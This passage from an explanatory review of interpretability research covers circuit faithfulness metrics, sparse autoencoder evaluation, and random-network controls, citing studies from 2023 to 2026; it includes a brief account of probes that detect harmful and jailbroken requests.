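| Replace activations at every token position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The circuit specifies edges at particular positions, so testing those edges at those positions matches it most closely. That test gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

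The last row in the table concerns the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has gaps of 2 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.75/2.25, or 78%. Taking percentages first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Both calculations hide the difference between the sentences. On the real task, some individual scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can match the model on average and still describe many examples badly.

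The seven earlier papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different combinations of settings. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found little consensus on method. Some of the variation is legitimate, because different replacements test different things. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the heads that supply it. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences preserves that information. Miller and colleagues therefore don't recommend one correct setting, but want researchers to state exactly which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

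Their experiments on the IOI circuit needed only a small model that anyone could download. Running the original test with a second kind of replacement would have revealed much of the problem in 2022, without a new theory or a known right answer.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common assumptions about circuits into statistical tests. *Equivalence* means that the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. *Independence* means that the network's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. *Minimality* means that every edge in the circuit should matter, which they tested by comparing the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing an irrelevant edge added at random.

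They applied the tests to two circuits that other researchers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The four discovered circuits were induction, IOI, one that predicts variable names in code documentation, and one that picks a plausible end date for an event, such as a year after 1973 for a war that began in 1973.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
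|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| End dates | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the end-date circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The two circuits that passed any tests came from toy models. Even these passes need some caution, because a circuit passes equivalence or independence when the test finds no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real violation.

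Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of edges. The IOI and end-date circuits were significantly more faithful than random sets containing 90% of the model's edges. Despite the failures, Wang and colleagues had found something real, but their IOI circuit was incomplete and larger than it needed to be.

A second control raised doubts about the evidence researchers often use to show that a circuit matters, which is that performance falls when they disable it. For IOI and end dates, replacing every activation in the model with its value from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from disabling a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

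### Patching part of an activation

Information such as which name came first may occupy only one direction in a component's activations. Researchers therefore began to patch single directions, and to search for useful ones automatically. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. If a and b are a component's activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from the first prompt into the second gives:

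patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b)v

Suppose the component has two units. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers read only the second, which is always zero. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and choose the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activation is then (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, so the output changes. A researcher could conclude that the network stores the relevant information along v, although the network does not normally use this pathway.

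Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for the IOI task in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argued that the same mechanism explains why editing a fact in a language model can succeed even in layers that do not seem to store it. To detect the problem, they removed the part of the direction that later calculations ignore and patched again. If the effect mostly disappears, the original result is suspect. They did not reject the technique, and gave an example in which further experiments confirmed that the model used the direction they had found.

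Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the criticized search method. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, with three hidden units that hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the obviously correct direction, and patching it from input 5 into input 1 does change the output to 5. But the proposed check removes the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, and the same patch then gives only 1.8. The check therefore makes a direction that both teams consider sound look suspect.

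Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. In the layers in question, patching produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much patching reduced the gap between the two names' scores. The low success rate weakens the case that researchers would often be fooled in practice, since many would notice that the answer rarely changed. But Wu and colleagues agree that the underlying geometry is common. A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control the output, and researchers still need other evidence that the network ordinarily uses it.

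### Circuits from slightly different data

A circuit also depends on which prompts researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and found a circuit for each. They compared the circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three tasks and three language models with up to about a billion weights. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. Circuits were more stable across newly generated prompts (average 0.790) and paraphrases (0.799).

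Some of the instability comes from the networks themselves. Using exact patching, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added more noise. Exact patching takes two forward passes for each edge on each prompt, so they could run it only on GPT-2 small for two tasks.

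The choice of method mattered even more. For the end-date task in one model, changing the settings produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with a typical circuit was only 0.086, yet the two reproduced the model's answers about equally well. These circuits had as few as 10 edges, so replacing a few changes the index a lot. The index also counts every edge equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a core of important edges might stay the same while less important ones change.

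Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. With attribution patching, this need not take much more computation, because a researcher can reuse the stored scores for each pair of prompts and repeat only the averaging and the selection of edges. Even so, they write that circuit papers seldom report uncertainty or stability.

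## 2023 and 2024: sparse autoencoders spread through shared tools and proxy metrics

Listing the components of a circuit explains a behaviour only if someone can say what each component does, and for many single neurons nobody can. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

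One possible cause is *superposition*. A layer of 512 neurons has only 512 perpendicular directions, but a language model may need to represent far more concepts than that. It could give each concept its own combination of neurons, using directions that overlap slightly, which would cause little confusion as long as only a few concepts were active at a time. If this hypothesis is right, researchers should study directions instead of neurons, and they need a way to find them. From 2023, many used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this.

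### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. It takes the activations x from one place in a language model, converts them into a longer list h, and uses h to rebuild x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each entry of h is a *latent*, and each column of W_D is the direction belonging to one latent. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

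The reconstruction term is small when x̂ is close to x, the sparsity term is small when most latents are zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for HTTP requests and (0.6, 0.8) for academic citations. The activation is (3.1, 3.9), λ is 0.1 and the biases are zero. Here are two ways to describe the activation:

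| Active latents | Reconstruction | Error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation = 5 | (3, 4) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Korean = 3.1, HTTP = 3.9 | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Training favours the single latent, even though two latents reproduce the activation exactly. The sparsity penalty is meant to do this, because a short list of concepts is easier to read. But if the text was an HTTP request containing Korean words, the two latents were the correct description, and the single latent indicates a citation that isn't there. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note that SAEs merge independent concepts like this in toy models, and list whether they also do so in real models as an open problem.

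### What the first papers tested

The first SAE papers contained more checks than most early saliency papers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small public models and used other language models to grade the latents. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a latent and wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten more fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

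They ran the same test on single neurons, random directions and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE's advantage was minimal. Scores also varied a lot within a dictionary. The first five latents of one SAE, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

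Cunningham and colleagues also tested an intervention on the IOI task. They patched latents from one sentence into another and measured how closely the model's predictions then matched those for the first. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components to reach the same match.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. They examined a few latents in detail and acknowledged picking ones that were easy to analyse. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model, with a different random seed, contained a closely matching latent (correlation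 0.91).

For a wider sample, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess what a neuron represented. The sample was small because the rating took so much labour.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a random control to test whether an SAE's latents might reflect only differences between texts, which show up in any network's activations. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than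 the text alone could explain. But they based this conclusion on inspecting the latents, without the blind ratings and automated scores they had used to compare latents with neurons.

The method for running a random control was therefore public by October 2023, and training the extra SAE it requires needed little compute for small models. Each of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on one GPU.

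In May 2024 Anthropic moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on it with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). One latent in the largest SAE responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. They tested four such latents, chosen because they were straightforward to interpret, by having another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each latent fitted its description. They also found latents related to deception and bioweapons, but warned readers not to conclude much from their mere existence, because a model can represent lying without itself lying.

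In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one. So although the largest had eight times as many latents, it had only about four times as many that activated on the sample.

### What the proxy metrics leave out

Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard either and used the training loss as a stand-in, with little confidence that it was the best choice. Four proxy metrics became common:

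| Metric | What researchers calculate | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in activations the SAE reproduces | Whether the model needs the part that is missing |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations | Whether single latents correspond to concepts |
| Active latents (L0) | Average number of non-zero latents per token | Whether the active latents are the right ones |
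| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a description | Whether the model uses the latent |

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean activation‖²)

The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could be noise or something the model relies on. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs at three kinds of location in a model left roughly similar shares of the variance unexplained, but inserting the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more in the residual stream than at the other two.

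Loss recovered measures that damage, on a scale set by what happens when researchers replace the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

This scale can make a poor reconstruction look good. When Cunningham and colleagues inserted a reconstruction into one layer of a small model, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69. To use invented figures, if replacing the layer's activations with zeros gave a loss of 10, the SAE would have recovered 93% of the loss, but if it gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would have recovered only 74%. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the increase in loss itself.

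Even a perfect reconstruction may explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time, by having a separate latent for every activation, like a dictionary with an entry for every sentence.

Rewarding SAEs for having few active latents can also distort what the latents mean. Suppose a chatbot has one direction for harmful requests and another for requests about poison, all of which are harmful. An SAE that represents both faithfully needs two active latents for a request about poison. It can use just one if it instead learns a latent for "poison" and another for "harmful, except poison", but anyone who uses the second latent to detect harm will then miss every request about poison. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. In practice, the exceptions can be arbitrary.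 For example, a latent for words starting with S might work on 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

Automated interpretability comes closest to testing what researchers care about, but the result depends on which texts they use. When the Arabic latent was highly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. A test with only the strongest examples would have missed this, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activations. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues later adopted, a language model reads 14 texts, 10 of them random, and picks those that should activate the latent. If none of the random texts happens to activate it, a model that picks nothing still classifies 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%.

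A high score also doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the model has learned (see *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

Bricken and colleagues considered a stricter test. A language model would predict every latent's activation from its description, and researchers would put these predictions into the original model to see how well it still worked. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token text. In this case, the cost is enough to explain skipping the check.

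### How the proxies became the target

In 2024, several teams published new SAE designs. One keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, and another sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such papers typically used reconstruction quality at a given sparsity as their main evidence, and their interpretability results were secondary or inconclusive.

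Lieberum and colleagues chose the threshold design, JumpReLU, for Gemma Scope because it gave slightly better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. But human ratings and automated scores showed little difference in interpretability between it and two rival designs. Researchers proposing a new design need some measure on which it beats existing ones, and reconstruction provided one more reliably than interpretability did. This fits the view that publication rewards shape which checks researchers run, although nobody has tested whether reviewers would have rejected these papers without better reconstruction results.

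The lack of known right answers was also an obstacle. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that experiments on language models were slow and offered no ground truth. The team therefore tried SAEs on small networks with programs compiled into their weights. It tried to compress these networks to make them more realistic, but found this very difficult without changing the program. It also tried a well-known toy model of superposition, but learned little about language models from it because it was too simple. The team considered automated interpretability a useful addition to "cheap metrics like L0 and loss recovered", but warned that it might introduce systematic biases.

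### The cost of a release and the ease of using it

In August 2024, Google DeepMind publicly released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for every layer of two open language models and selected layers of a third. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents. Training the SAEs took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

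Storage was also a challenge because an SAE learns from billions of activations, each a list of thousands of numbers. The 8 billion activations from one location in the 9-billion-weight model filled about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (about 20,000 tebibytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

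Training a single SAE was much more manageable. An SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per training step on eight of Google's chips. At 4,096 activations per step, training on 8 billion activations takes about 1.95 million steps, or roughly a day, not counting the time needed to generate the activations.

Once DeepMind had done this work, other researchers could download the results for free. They also had convenient software. TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and overwriting a language model's activations, and SAELens is a library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a latent, see the texts that activate it and read a proposed description, without writing code. Its founders worked with DeepMind on an interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*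 (2026) describes the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 and which covers the full Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

These tools let a researcher load an SAE and inspect a latent within minutes, but they did little to make the harder checks easier. Gemma Scope included no SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the same model, so anyone who wanted that control had to generate the activations and train an SAE. Tests on practical tasks existed, but they were scattered across papers with separate code. A check had once taken an hour, as long as training the SAE, but now took a day or more, while downloading an SAE took only a few minutes.

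DeepMind could have removed much of this obstacle, since a team that had trained more than 2,000 SAEs would have needed little extra compute to train a few more on a randomised model. Lieberum and colleagues did acknowledge that researchers had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they listed as open problems whether SAEs find a model's true concepts and how they compare with fair baselines on real tasks. They released the SAEs partly so that others could investigate these questions. That is a respectable reason to publish before validating, but it left the checking to people with far less compute.

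### SAEBench

Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) dates the first public version of its ready-made set of broader tests to 10 December 2024, 14 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and four months after Gemma Scope. Version 1.0 followed in March 2025.

SAEBench combines the proxies with tests of whether an SAE separates concepts cleanly enough to be useful. One test uses a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender because of its training data. The test switches off a few gender-related latents and measures whether the classifier predicts professions more accurately. Another test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

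The full set of tests takes 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of preparation that users can reuse across SAEs. The basic measurements of sparsity and reconstruction take nine of those minutes. Training a large SAE takes much longer than the full set, which suggests that most of the work in these tests had been designing them and writing the code.

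Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the proxies did not reliably predict the other results. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at once, were slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Larger SAEs generally scored better on both loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs they had worse feature absorption and did less well on the gender test. A team that followed the proxies would have kept building larger SAEs without noticing these problems.

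None of the benchmark's eight metrics compares an SAE with one trained on a random network, and some of its scores are noisy because they depend on a small number of labelled concepts. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark built on artificial data with known answers, calls the existing tests on language models too noisy to tell better designs from worse ones.

### DeepMind's verdict on its own work

In 2024, the DeepMind team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team later concluded that it had made serious tactical errors that year. It had judged its progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and it came to believe that it would have progressed much faster by testing them on concrete tasks.

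The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something a person could read. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether this was possible. Researchers had shown that the method still ran on the largest models, and new designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned far more from practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing.

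This is one team's hindsight, from an argument for its new way of working. It is still strong evidence that a lack of compute was not the reason in this case, because the same team had enough to train Gemma Scope. The team also had the skills to build a downstream test. It instead described a bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because their usefulness did not seem to justify the field's investment, but it still valued them for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

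## 2025 and 2026: the missing baselines and random controls are run

In March 2025, 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published a forum post comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Linear probes are older and far simpler than sparse autoencoders. This was one of the practical tasks that changed the team's mind.

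### Harmful requests in disguise

The team studied Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that Gemma Scope covers. The training set had 4,046 requests, with harmful ones from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came inside a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get past a chatbot's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character. Other requests looked harmful because they contained a nasty text, but they only asked how many words it had. Another 3,850 requests tested whether a probe still worked *out of distribution*, on data unlike its training examples. These came mostly from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

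A *dense* linear probe could use every activation at one layer, while the SAE probes could use only one latent or a small group. The team expected the SAE probes to do better out of distribution, because a probe that relies on a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The dense probes classified nearly every request correctly, including those out of distribution. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled similar new requests well, but did distinctly worse out of distribution, where the team had expected them to beat the dense probes.

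The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of a conversation, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data to make the comparison fairer. This closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and dense linear probes in detecting harmful requests. The gap was generally small when the SAE probes used five or more latents, and the best single latent from the retrained SAEs sometimes came close to the dense probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

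The team could not say why. Gemma may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn, or it may have no single such concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many others. In hindsight, they were also less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version, some of the harmless examples were questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. Smith and colleagues noticed this because one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. They cleaned the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probes too, since the probes would otherwise have learned the same shortcut. They think they could have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time.

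### 113 datasets and better baselines

One task might have been a bad fit for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They asked whether a researcher who already had the five classifiers would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower test performance if the method does better on the validation data than on the test data. Suppose the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 on both, while an SAE probe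 scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The researcher picks the SAE probe and gets a test score of 0.88 instead of 0.90.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they also tried very small training sets (as few as two examples), unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and wrong labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

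In some of their early results, SAEs had seemed to help find misleading patterns in a dataset, spot poor-quality data and detect information spread over many words. In each case, the researchers then got similar results with a simpler method. To find misleading patterns, for example, they read the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. If they had stopped looking for baselines earlier, they could have published three successes for SAEs. They found only a few earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. Each examined a single example, and the rigour of their baselines varied.

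In SAEBench's gender test, a researcher switches off gender-related latents to make a biography classifier fairer. Sam Marks, who helped develop the underlying method, reports that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He still thinks the SAE approach could be useful on harder problems of this kind, but he is less confident that it will work.

Another negative result came from *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, reported that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay by one of the AxBench researchers, repeats this finding and adds that researchers look for representations with few active latents because they think these will be more interpretable, an assumption that a benchmark can test.

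Most of these baselines already existed. Kantamneni and colleagues trace probing to 2016, and fitting a logistic regression takes far less computation than training an SAE. But before Gemma Scope, comparing the two on a model of this size usually meant training the SAEs first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, also worked on Gemma Scope.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

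These baselines tested whether SAEs are useful, while a random control tests whether the usual scores depend on anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a shuffled model in 2023, but they judged the result by reading its latents. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the standard scores to SAEs trained on transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that the interpretability scores and reconstruction metrics were similar to those for trained models.

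The paper's title has changed. Other researchers cite it as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which suggests that the problem lies in the SAE, while the newer title suggests it lies in the metrics. Heap and colleagues conclude that the common metrics are useful but insufficient, and they want researchers to run random baselines routinely. They also want measures of how abstract a latent is, because a latent for a single word can get a high score without showing that the model has learned anything.

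### A significance test for dead salmons

Probes can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model whose weights were all random, so it had learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive.

They propose turning the random control into a significance test. The researcher calculates a score, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for B random copies:

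p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the result is significant only if the trained network beats every one of them. If one copy matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Result against random guessing or a simple baseline | Result against 20 randomised networks |
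|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer does better, by a wide margin | No layer is significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| The location of a named place | Even the word embeddings do better | The final layers are significantly better |

The test therefore removes many positive findings, but not all. In the third experiment, the randomised networks kept their trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer. These embeddings already contain some geographical information, so the comparison shows what the later layers add.

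Twenty random copies is a small number for a study that tests many layers. The original dead salmon appeared to respond because the neuroscientists had tested thousands of places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. The model in the film-review experiment has 12 layers, so a standard correction would lower the significance threshold for each layer from 0.05 to about 0.004. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random copies, which is still manageable for a small probe.

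Researchers had been training probes on random networks since at least 2018, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper contributed a general recipe for comparisons with random networks. It also calls passing this test "a very low bar", since a method can beat random networks and still allow several incompatible explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested three controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model intact. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In the first control, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In the second, they trained the directions too but kept them close to their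 random starting points. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the decoder directions and the thresholds at which latents become active.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. These are the results for one popular design with about 160 latents active at a time, averaged over three runs:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Editing score |
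|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score comes from tests like the one in SAEBench that makes a model place Paris in Japan. On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best control scored 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some latents in the controls even seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as words about people's kindness.

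Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that their controls match trained SAEs. They take the best control separately for each measure, and no single control comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better on probe accuracy in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

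The strongest control is also only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, so it can learn when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also let the directions change, but required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. For comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

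Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probe accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their main point that the scores are weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the right directions.

A failed run on Llama 3 8B is even stronger evidence. One of the controls collapsed and explained none of the variance, and a probe on its latents did no better than chance. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

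Korznikov and colleagues were not hostile outsiders, since most of them had published their own SAE design the year before.

### What the controls would have cost

Training each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. The cost of the three controls is therefore:

one SAE: 3 × 12 = 36 GPU-hours

a release of 400 SAEs: 400 × 36 = 14,400 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $72 for one SAE and $28,800 for the release. The larger job would take six days on 100 GPUs. Running each control three times to measure how much the scores vary would triple these figures.

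Controls for a real release can take much more compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, while DeepMind stored 8 billion activations for a single location in Gemma 2 9B. If compute grows in proportion to training data, the controls would take 16 times as many GPU-hours, or about 230,000 for 400 SAEs, and more for a larger model. At any scale, training three controls for every SAE would quadruple the training compute.

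But a team can test its metrics without running controls for every SAE. Running the three controls for 10 of the 400 SAEs means training 30 more, which adds 7.5% to the training cost. For a paper about a single small SAE, the full set of controls takes a day and a half on one GPU. Cost is therefore a reasonable excuse for limiting controls to a sample of a large release, but a poor excuse for skipping them entirely.

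### How defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

One reply is that a random network still carries information about its input. Each word enters as its own list of random numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without making them all alike. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "nature", and the description "the word nature" will correctly predict when that latent is active. Sentiment in film reviews can be predicted for a similar reason. The average activation shows roughly which words a review contains, and "terrible" is a good clue to the sentiment whether or not the network has learned what the word means.

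If so, the latents in a random network are real patterns in the text, and the SAE is not malfunctioning when it finds them. But a high interpretability score still does not separate what a model has learned from patterns already present in the text.

Another reply is that detection was the wrong test. A linear probe starts with thousands of labelled examples of a concept, while an SAE gets no labels and may be better suited to discovering concepts. In a discussion of the DeepMind post, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that isn't specific to SAEs.

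One of the DeepMind researchers answered that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a clear gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also stressed that this experiment was not the only reason for giving SAEs a lower priority. Several other practical tests had failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. Another member of the team now compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group similar data into categories that need not be the true ones. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs that way.

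If SAEs are mainly a tool for discovery, they also need to be compared with other discovery methods. The same DeepMind researcher said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, some of which need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training beforehand. The question-mark latent was a small but real discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues made similar ones by reading the texts that activated a linear probe.

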